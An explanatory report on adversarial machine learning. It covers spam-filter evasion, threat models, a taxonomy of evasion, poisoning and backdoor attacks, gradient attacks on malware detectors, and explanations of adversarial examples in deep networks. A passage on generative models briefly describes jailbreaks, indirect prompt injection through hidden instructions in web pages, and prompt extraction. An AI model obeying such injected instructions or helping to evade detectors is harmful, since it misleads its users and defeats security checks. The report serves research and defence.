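# Adversarial inputs in machine learning and in AI safety research

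## What is adversarial machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned systems fail when someone chooses the data to make them fail. Researchers began publishing on it in 2004 with attacks on spam filters, which are still the easiest example to start with. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a conference keynote on two decades of such attacks, uses a stock tip that opens "Start 2007 with a bang!" and promises a winner for the reader's portfolio. The filter in the example gives each word on a list a weight, with +2 for *start* and +1 each for *bang*, *portfolio*, *winner* and *year*. Words typical of the recipient's ordinary mail have negative weights, such as −3 for *university* and −4 for *campus*. The filter adds up the weights of the words present and blocks any message whose total is above zero. The stock tip totals +6, so the filter blocks it.

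The spammer then writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which are not on the list, and adds the word *campus* to the end. The three remaining spam words add 1 each and *campus* subtracts 4, so the total is −1. The message goes through, and a human reader still gets the same stock tip.

The reworded email is an *adversarial input*: data that someone chose to make a learned system fail. A filter that is right about nearly all the mail it normally receives can still misclassify this message, because the spammer chose its words to exploit the filter's weights. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the same attack on filters that use language models instead of word counts. The attacker works out which words occur only in legitimate mail and adds a few of them to the spam. A language model can also do the rewording. In *Next-Generation Phishing*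 (2024), Gmail's spam filter was 96.8% accurate on the original emails and 88.0% accurate on a set that a language model had rephrased.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A spam filter is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes (here, spam and legitimate mail). A developer collects *training data*, in this case old emails with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the filter's numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels. The developer then measures the error rate on *test data*, labelled examples that were not used in training. "Test time" can mean this evaluation, but security researchers also use it for the whole period after release, when the model handles live inputs.

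The algorithm reduces a number called the *loss*, which is large when the output is wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. For a spam message with total score $s$, a common choice is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The original stock tip, at $s=6$, has a loss of about 0.002, and the reworded one, at $s=-1$, has a loss of about 1.31.

The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change, and it points in the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the slopes with respect to the input to change the input and raise the loss. In Biggio's filter, the slope for each word is its weight times a common negative factor, so the weights are enough to show that deleting *start* or adding *campus* raises the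 loss. A deep neural network has many layers of weights, so nobody can find the slopes by inspection, but the software that trains the network can also compute them for an attacker.

Many of the field's newer targets are *language models*. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of a text, then train them further on sample answers and human ratings. *Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour match what its designers intend, and this further training is a large part of aligning a language model.

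### The i.i.d. assumption and two ways to break it

A test-set error rate is evidence about future performance only if future inputs resemble the test set. Researchers usually make this precise by assuming that all training and test examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). If the examples are emails, "independent" means that one email has no bearing on what the next will be, and "identically distributed" means that tomorrow's emails come from the same mix as yesterday's. An attacker can violate either assumption, as Goodfellow pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018).

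Unusual inputs violate the assumption that data are identically distributed. Goodfellow's example is a stop sign that researchers altered to make a vision system misread it. The reworded stock tip also violates the assumption, since few ordinary emails contain both "b4ng" and *campus*. Most research on attacks against finished models has studied a restricted case in which the attacker slightly modifies a randomly chosen natural input, so the new distribution stays close to the old one.

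Breaking the "independent" half takes no modification at all. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, and then sends that one again and again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through the numbers for an image classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The first mistake turns up after 50 tries on average. The attacker repeats it for the remaining 9,950, and the classifier ends up wrong 99.51% of the time. In general, with natural error rate $r$ and $m$ submissions, the error rate under attack is

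$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

The formula gives 99.50% because it leaves out the first mistake itself. For any $r$ above zero, this value approaches 1 as $m$ grows. To hold the attacker's success rate to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need a natural error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought it reasonable to believe that on many tasks even the best possible classifier has a higher error rate than that.

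Defences against modified inputs don't help much here. The main one, *adversarial training*, trains a model on inputs found by searching for its failures, and it generally leaves the error rate on natural inputs unchanged or raises it. Randomising the output is only a partial fix, because if the wrong class is the more likely answer for even one input, the attacker can find that input and succeed more than half the time. Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after release as a research direction, and said that his toy version was not a real-world security measure.

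### Threat models

The arithmetic assumes that failed attempts have no consequences and that any mistake will do. Goodfellow compared two cases in which these assumptions hold to very different degrees. In the first, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. A failed attempt may end in arrest, so the intruder can't rely on trial and error unless they can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. In the second, someone wants to get a faked image past a detector. They can keep uploading candidates from anonymous accounts until one succeeds, then spread that image everywhere as one that appears to have been verified. A detector that is 99% accurate on a random sample could be close to useless against this person.

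A *threat model* is an explicit set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, and can change. Biggio and Roli (2017) spelled out each part in their survey *Wild Patterns*.

Attackers differ in the kind of damage they want to cause. An *integrity* violation gets something past the system while it keeps working normally for everyone else, as the stock tip did. An *availability* violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for instance by causing a filter to block their real mail. A *privacy* violation extracts information about the model, its data or its users. Attackers also differ in how specific an error they need. A spammer needs only one kind of error, spam classified as legitimate mail. The intruder at the entrance needs the system to mistake him for a specific person with access, not just to misidentify him.

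Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge as a list of four things, $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. An attacker who has all four mounts a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most send queries and look at the answers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test with it because it approximates the worst case. Goodfellow complained that papers use "black-box" for quite different amounts of access, and Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge. For example, a person attacking a classifier of animals can safely guess that its training data was pictures of animals. The attacker can then train a substitute model on similar pictures and mount a white-box attack on it. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original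 too.

An attacker's capability is defined by which data they can change and under what constraints. Some attackers can change the training data, while others can change only the inputs to the trained model. The constraints depend on the application. For example, a malware author has to keep the malware working, and a spammer promoting a stock has to keep the tip readable.

Goodfellow also considers the order of moves, which many papers leave unstated. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. This happened with text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. The website is the attacker in this case, since it moves first and tries to fool a neural network, and machines have been able to read the letters since 2013. If the defender commits first and the attacker can study the defence, defending is extremely hard. Goodfellow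 considers this the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

### Measuring the size of a change

For images, researchers usually write the attacker's capability as a single number. Take an image of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

$$x = (0.20,\ 0.50,\ 0.90), \qquad x' = (0.23,\ 0.48,\ 0.90).$$

The change is $\delta = x' - x = (0.03,\ -0.02,\ 0)$. Its *L-infinity norm*, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the size of its largest entry, ignoring signs, which is 0.03 here. A *perturbation bound* ε caps that number. With ε = 0.03, the attacker may make this change, or move all three pixels by 0.03 at once. Darkening only the third pixel by 0.10 would exceed the bound. Other norms measure the change differently. L0 counts the altered pixels (2), L1 adds up the sizes (0.05), and L2 is straight-line distance (about 0.036).

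Researchers bound the size of the change so that they know the right answer for the attacked image. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the bound is there to keep the change invisible. Researchers cannot pay people to label every attacked image, so they assume that anything close enough to a labelled picture of a 4 is still a 4, and they need a distance for which this holds. Goodfellow compared distances on a standard set of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. When he added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4, the noisy copy lay at an L2 distance of 4.8 from the original. The closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, lay only 2.83 apart, so by L2 a 4 can be nearer to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. L-infinity gets the order right, with 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits. Intuitively, it stops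 the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels, where it could erase a stroke or draw a new one.

The L-infinity norm is much less useful outside images. In Biggio's filter, a word is either present or absent, so every change has size 1. The reworded stock tip is therefore as far from the original as an email with every word replaced. Even for images, Goodfellow considered contests within a norm bound a tool for basic research, irrelevant to most practical purposes.

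### Types of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage attacked | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes only what the finished model receives | Deployment | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Changes the data from which the model learns | Training | Availability if the model gets worse across the board, integrity if it fails on chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Plants a behaviour in training, then triggers it with a chosen pattern in the input | Training, then deployment | Integrity |
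| Model extraction | Queries the model to recover its design or weights, or to build a working copy | Deployment | Privacy (of the model) |
| Privacy attacks on data | Queries the model to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a certain person's record | Deployment | Privacy (of the data) |

This matches the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2 E2025. NIST has since flagged an error on the first page of the attack index, so the main text is the safer guide. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. They class model extraction as a privacy attack, where traditional computer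 security would say "confidentiality", and explain that this field has tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about people. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy of a model can plan an evasion attack with close to white-box knowledge.

For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add *misuse enablement* to the usual three attacker goals. The attacker tries to get around restrictions that the owner placed on the model's outputs. A spam filter has no such restrictions. The best-known case is the *jailbreak*, a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the model's user. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who hides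 instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and for this they add a new attacker capability, *resource control*. Indirect injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They also list prompt extraction, which recovers the hidden instructions that a developer has given a model. This part of the taxonomy is still changing. NIST first published the guidelines in January 2024, and Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* reports that the 2025 edition updated and restructured the generative section.

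The rest of this report covers evasion and poisoning, including backdoors and the newer attacks on language models that work in the same ways. It leaves out model extraction and privacy attacks on data because they leak information without making the system misbehave. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, from adversarial machine learning. AI safety researchers have nevertheless applied the idea of an adversarial input to some of these failures, where it's much less clear that it fits.

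## How did research on attacking classifiers begin?

Spammers were attacking learned filters before anyone studied the attacks. By 2004 they were padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and filter developers countered each trick by hand. At the MIT Spam Conference in January of that year, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could automate the padding. The attacker sends thousands of copies of one spam message, each with a few random words added, and notes which copies get through. The attacker then trains a second filter on these results to find which words help spam get through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, pointed out that an attacker who adds random words learns very little if the filter blocks every copy.

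Padding works because the popular filters of the time, like the one in the stock-tip example, added up one score per word. A *naive Bayes* filter, the most common type, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and scores the word by the logarithm of the ratio:

$$s(w)=\ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

A word 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail scores about 3.0, and a word equally common in both scores zero. (The "naive" part is the assumption that words occur independently of one another within each class, which is what allows the filter to add the scores.)

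Suppose the filter blocks any message that totals more than 2.0. A spam message contains two words that score 3.0 and 1.5, and the rest of its words are neutral. The total is 4.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then appends three words that score −1.2, −0.8 and −0.7. The total falls to 1.8, so the filter lets the message through, and people can still read it.

### A game between filter and spammer

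Seven months after Graham-Cumming's talk, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this contest into a formal game. The filter gains or loses utility depending on whether it classifies each message correctly. The spammer gains utility when a spam message gets through but pays for each change, because a heavily altered message sells less. Their spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter:

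$$\min \sum_i W_i(x_i, x_i') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big[s(x_i)-s(x_i')\big] \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

Here $W_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and the gap is the message's total minus the threshold, which is 2.5 in the example above. If every added word costs the same, the spammer should start with the words that have the most negative scores. The first two words lower the total by only 2.0, so the spammer needs all three. If longer words cost more, choosing which words to add becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, though Dalvi and colleagues found an approximate method that was fast enough. The spammer sends the altered message only if the changes cost less than a delivered message is worth.

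The filter can then use the same reasoning in reverse. When a message arrives, it works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is what the spammer's best strategy makes of $x$. A message that totals 1.8 and contains three strongly innocent words now looks suspicious, since taking those words out leaves a typical piece of spam.

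Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They set the value of a delivered spam message at 20 and the cost of a word at 1, so the spammer could afford about 20 words. In another version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message costs the filter ten times as much as missing a spam message:

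| Filter | Attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary naive Bayes | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The attack that added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the adversary-aware filter countered it completely. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary filter did when there was no attack. This is because a skilled spammer rarely sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be an odd but legitimate email.

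These numbers overstate the defence's strength, though, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed that the filter made no allowance for an attack. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with both sides adapting, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values instead of converging. Once spammers adopt a set of innocent words, those words start to count as evidence of spam, so the spammers drop them. The words then look innocent again, and the spammers return to them.

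### Attacking a filter without knowing its weights

Dalvi's spammer also knows every weight in the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker needs to find a message that gets through and is nearly as good for the attacker as any that would, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek called a type of classifier learnable if an attacker can do this with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

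For linear filters over words that are either present or absent, they proved that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also proved that an attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attacker then undoes changes one at a time, or replaces two changes with one, for as long as the message still passes. If some passing message needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score by more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with that one.

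Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters that they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a *maximum entropy* filter, which also adds up word scores but tunes all of them together to separate the two classes. When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. However, disguising one message took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. The medians exclude runs in which the search failed to get started, which were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs.

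A list of good words is more economical, because a spammer can reuse it for every message. In their other 2005 study, Lowd and Meek compared several ways of drawing one up and estimated how many words it would take to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes things worse | Makes things worse |
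| Words most frequent in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Words found by querying the filter | 30 | 30 |

The ranges cover four collections of English text, including news articles and online discussions. Random words backfired because so many spammers had already used them, as Graham-Cumming had noticed. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summed up the study as evidence that adding random or common words didn't work against naive Bayes. That summary is fair for the first two rows, but the attack in the third row also needs no access to the filter, only some public text and a collection of spam.

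To find words by querying, the attacker takes one legitimate and one spam message and changes words one by one until the classification flips. This yields a message that the filter only just blocks, which might total 2.1 in the worked example. The attacker then adds each candidate word to this message in turn, and any word that gets it through must have a negative score.

Lowd and Meek found that which of two spam filters was more secure depended on the attacker's access, and the more accurate filter was not always the safer one. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied on more extreme word scores. Lowd and Meek rescaled the scores so that adding words with a total score of −1 would get half the blocked spam through. The most negative word scored −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. An attacker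 who can find such words therefore needs only one to supply most of the −1 against maximum entropy, while an attacker who has to guess tends to do better against naive Bayes. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

### Three ways to classify an attack

Dalvi's and Lowd's teams both studied a spammer who rewrites their message after the filter is trained. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues described a wider range of attacks and classified them along three axes. Biggio and Roli based the threat model described in the previous section on this scheme.

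*Influence* describes which data the attacker can reach. Most researchers now call Barreno's *causative* attacks poisoning and the *exploratory* ones evasion. *Specificity* describes which inputs the attacker cares about. A spammer's attack is *indiscriminate* if the spammer wants any of their messages to get through, and *targeted* if a particular message needs to reach a particular company. The *security violation* is the kind of harm, such as a loss of integrity or availability.

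The axes are independent, so they also cover attacks quite unlike padding a message with good words. For instance, someone could mark a rival firm's newsletters as spam until a shared filter learns to block that firm's mail. This attack is causative, targeted and aimed at availability. The term "targeted" has since become confusing, because some later researchers use it for attacks where the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, whatever the input. Biggio and Roli treat whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer as a separate property, *error specificity*.

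### Image spam and the arms race

Meanwhile, spammers began in 2005 to evade the word scores by putting their message in an attached picture, which left text filters with little to analyze. Biggio and Roli use this case to explain how security develops as an arms race. Spammers sent huge volumes of image spam in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded by keeping digital signatures of known spam images and using optical character recognition to extract the text. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which made the text hard for software to read and made the pictures look much like CAPTCHAs. Defenders next trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the images. Image spam eventually declined, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

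Biggio and Roli call this pattern a *reactive* arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and devises a countermeasure. In a *proactive* arms race, the designer models a plausible attacker before release, simulates the attack, measures the damage and adds a defence if the damage is serious enough. Dalvi's adversary-aware filter is an early example.

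Image spam also shows that a proactive designer depends heavily on anticipating what attackers might do. In Dalvi's model, a spammer can add words or replace them with synonyms, each at a known cost. The model doesn't include moving the entire message into a picture, so simulating attacks within it would not have predicted image spam.

### Gradient attacks on PDF malware detectors

The filters in all of these studies were linear, and many researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. An attacker can see what to change from a linear filter's weights. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of good words.

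There was some evidence for this hope. In early 2013, in a passage that Biggio's keynote reproduces, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported on a detector for malicious PDF files. It was a *support vector machine* (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary leaving a wide margin between two classes. Their most aggressive attack succeeded half the time against a straight boundary, but for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a curved one based on the RBF kernel. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

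Later that year both men were among the eight authors who showed that an attacker doesn't have to invert it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and let $x^0$ be the attacker's original file:

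$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The attacker wants the lowest possible score within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original input. A score just below the threshold would evade the detector, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker computes the gradient of the score function $g$ at the current input and takes a small step downhill. If the step goes beyond the allowed distance, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. They repeat this until the score stops falling. Each step requires only the gradient at the current input, however complicated $g$ is elsewhere.

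Going downhill can also lead to a strange region with no training data, where the score has levelled off while still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional term that rewards the attacker for resembling legitimate examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$, $h$ sets how near $x$ must be to count as close, and $\lambda$ sets how much this *mimicry* matters.

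They first illustrated the method on handwritten digits, with a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. The attacker could change the image by 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered 3 barely resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as a 7. Adding mimicry made the image look like a mixture of the two digits.

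The PDF experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, while adding content is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. This gives a second constraint, $x^0 \le x$, and makes $d_{\max}$ the number of keywords added. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

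Adding five to ten keywords almost always evaded the linear SVM, usually by raising the count of the same keyword repeatedly. SVMs with the RBF kernel required more added keywords to evade but also failed, and mimicry made the attack much more successful for some settings. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments as the first to show that an attacker could evade nonlinear malware detectors.

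Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because the attack had almost no slope to follow. The network's output $g$ ran from 0 to 1, and its slope contained the factor $g(1-g)$. When the network scores a file as 99.9% likely to be malicious, this factor is about 0.001, so the attack stops almost at once. Mimicry gave the attacker a direction to move in, and evasion became far more common. Goodfellow calls the general problem *gradient masking*, in which a defence can deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without making the decision boundary any more secure.

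The attacker didn't need the real detector's weights either. Biggio and colleagues labelled just 100 files by querying the real detector, trained a surrogate of the same type on them, and attacked the surrogate. Without mimicry, these attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of the detector. The experiments were small and the networks had a single hidden layer, but the results refuted the idea that a nonlinear classifier is safe just because its weights are hard to interpret.

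### When did the field begin?

Many later papers date the field to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep network. Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning. They trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and list other activity before 2014, including a 2007 workshop at a leading machine learning conference and a series of annual workshops on AI and security. They argue that research on deep networks has independently rediscovered phenomena that security researchers had already explored. Both have a stake in the earlier date because they co-wrote the 2013 paper, but the dates support them. If anything, 2004 is a little late, since they also mention earlier work in which Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers.

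The two sides mostly agree about who first used gradients to attack a neural network. Biggio and colleagues presented their paper in September 2013, and Szegedy's appeared online late that year. Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, acknowledges that Biggio's came out first but describes the discoveries as concurrent. The earliest written record he has of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. In his keynote, Biggio likewise calls Szegedy's result an independent discovery. The basic step also had a precedent, a 2002 technique for interpreting classifiers that Biggio and colleagues say inspired theirs.

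Goodfellow and Biggio differ more over *transfer*, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing it, while Biggio's keynote lists the surrogate attack among the contributions of the 2013 paper. Each claim has some merit. The PDF attacks did carry over from one model to another, but Biggio and colleagues had built the surrogate to copy its target.

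The two groups had come to the problem for different reasons. The security researchers started with an attacker who had something to gain and limited resources. They measured a change by the burden it placed on that attacker, and it did not have to be invisible. They contributed explicit threat models, realistic constraints such as being able only to add content, and attacks that aimed for a confident mistake. Szegedy's group wanted to understand how deep networks make decisions. It looked for the smallest change that would alter a decision and showed how small that change could be. The groups also published in different places and worked on different data, which made it easy for the newer group to overlook the older one.

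Goodfellow adds a reason why the earlier work attracted little attention outside security. Until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that one more mistake, on a picture designed to cause it, was not very interesting. Once they began to match human accuracy on several benchmarks, it became surprising that a change nobody could see would make them fail.

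## Why can a tiny change fool a deep network?

Researchers generally assumed that if a deep network labelled a picture correctly, it would give nearly identical pictures the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption was wrong. They took an image $x$ that the network $f$ classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

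$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$. They then adjusted the weighting to get a small change that still produced the wrong label.

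The method worked on every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, in all the networks they studied. They got AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label a random selection of photographs as ostriches, using changes that are hard to see even when the altered photographs are next to the originals. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still got 51% of them right. An adversarial change with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

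They also tested whether these images would fool other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. All three got about 2% of ordinary test images wrong. The table gives their error rates on images altered to fool A:

| Change to the test images | A | B (same data, different layers) | C (different data, same layers) |
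|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to a size of 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change only just fools network A, so it's not surprising that it often fails on the other networks. When enlarged by more than half, the change fooled C on 43% of the images, even though C had seen none of A's training images. The errors therefore couldn't be accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, which are very improbable but so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. They said they did not understand the phenomenon deeply.

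### The linear explanation

A year later, two of the same researchers helped propose nearly the opposite explanation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because of pockets.

Their argument starts with a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, $w^\top x$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input, the score moves by $w^\top\eta$. Under an L-infinity bound of ε, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then moves by

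$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The bound ε limits the change to each pixel, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, each pixel can shift the score by only 0.0003, but together they can shift it by 3.0. That would raise a score of −1 to 2, and the corresponding probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, from 0.27 to 0.88.

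If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total is $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.0003 = 0.03$, a hundredth of the aligned change, and the probability stays at about 0.27. This is why a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen.

A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. Their *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes an image in one step:

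$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The method takes much less computation than Szegedy's search because it computes the gradient only once. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, changing each pixel of an 8-bit image by one brightness level was enough to change the label it gave an example photograph. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A plain linear classifier got 99.9% wrong, which is evidence against the idea that the problem comes from the complexity of deep networks.

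When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets. The near-linearity also helps explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same task should end up with similar weights and be vulnerable in similar directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

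Near-linear behaviour does not explain every error. *RBF networks*, which respond only to inputs close to stored patterns and are far from linear, still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, though with an average confidence of 1.2%. They also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that developers face a trade-off, because near-linear behaviour makes modern networks both easy to train and easy to fool.

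Five years later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and one can calculate exactly where a straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses between pieces. If the network were linear around the image, the line would stay within one piece, but it crossed many. Lines in FGSM directions also tended to cross more pieces than lines in random directions.

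That refutes the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but the attack doesn't need perfect linearity. It works as long as most of the slopes keep their signs as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that this often holds for small changes, where FGSM gives nearly the same result as a more careful search. For larger changes, a search in many steps found damaging directions that pointed partly against the original gradient. So the linear argument is probably a good approximation close to the image and a worse one further away.

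The argument also takes the network's weights as given. It explains how thousands of small effects add up, but not why training would make the network respond to patterns that people can't see.

### Features that predict the label but are invisible to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use these patterns because they are good evidence. A *feature* in their framework is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

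$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is also robust if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is a *non-robust feature*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a model from using these features.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly maximizing accuracy can favor a measurement that is easy to attack. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it's more reliable. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights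 of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, they can turn the second measurement of a typical cat into that of a typical dog, and accuracy falls to about 8%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 84% of the time normally and 79% under attack.

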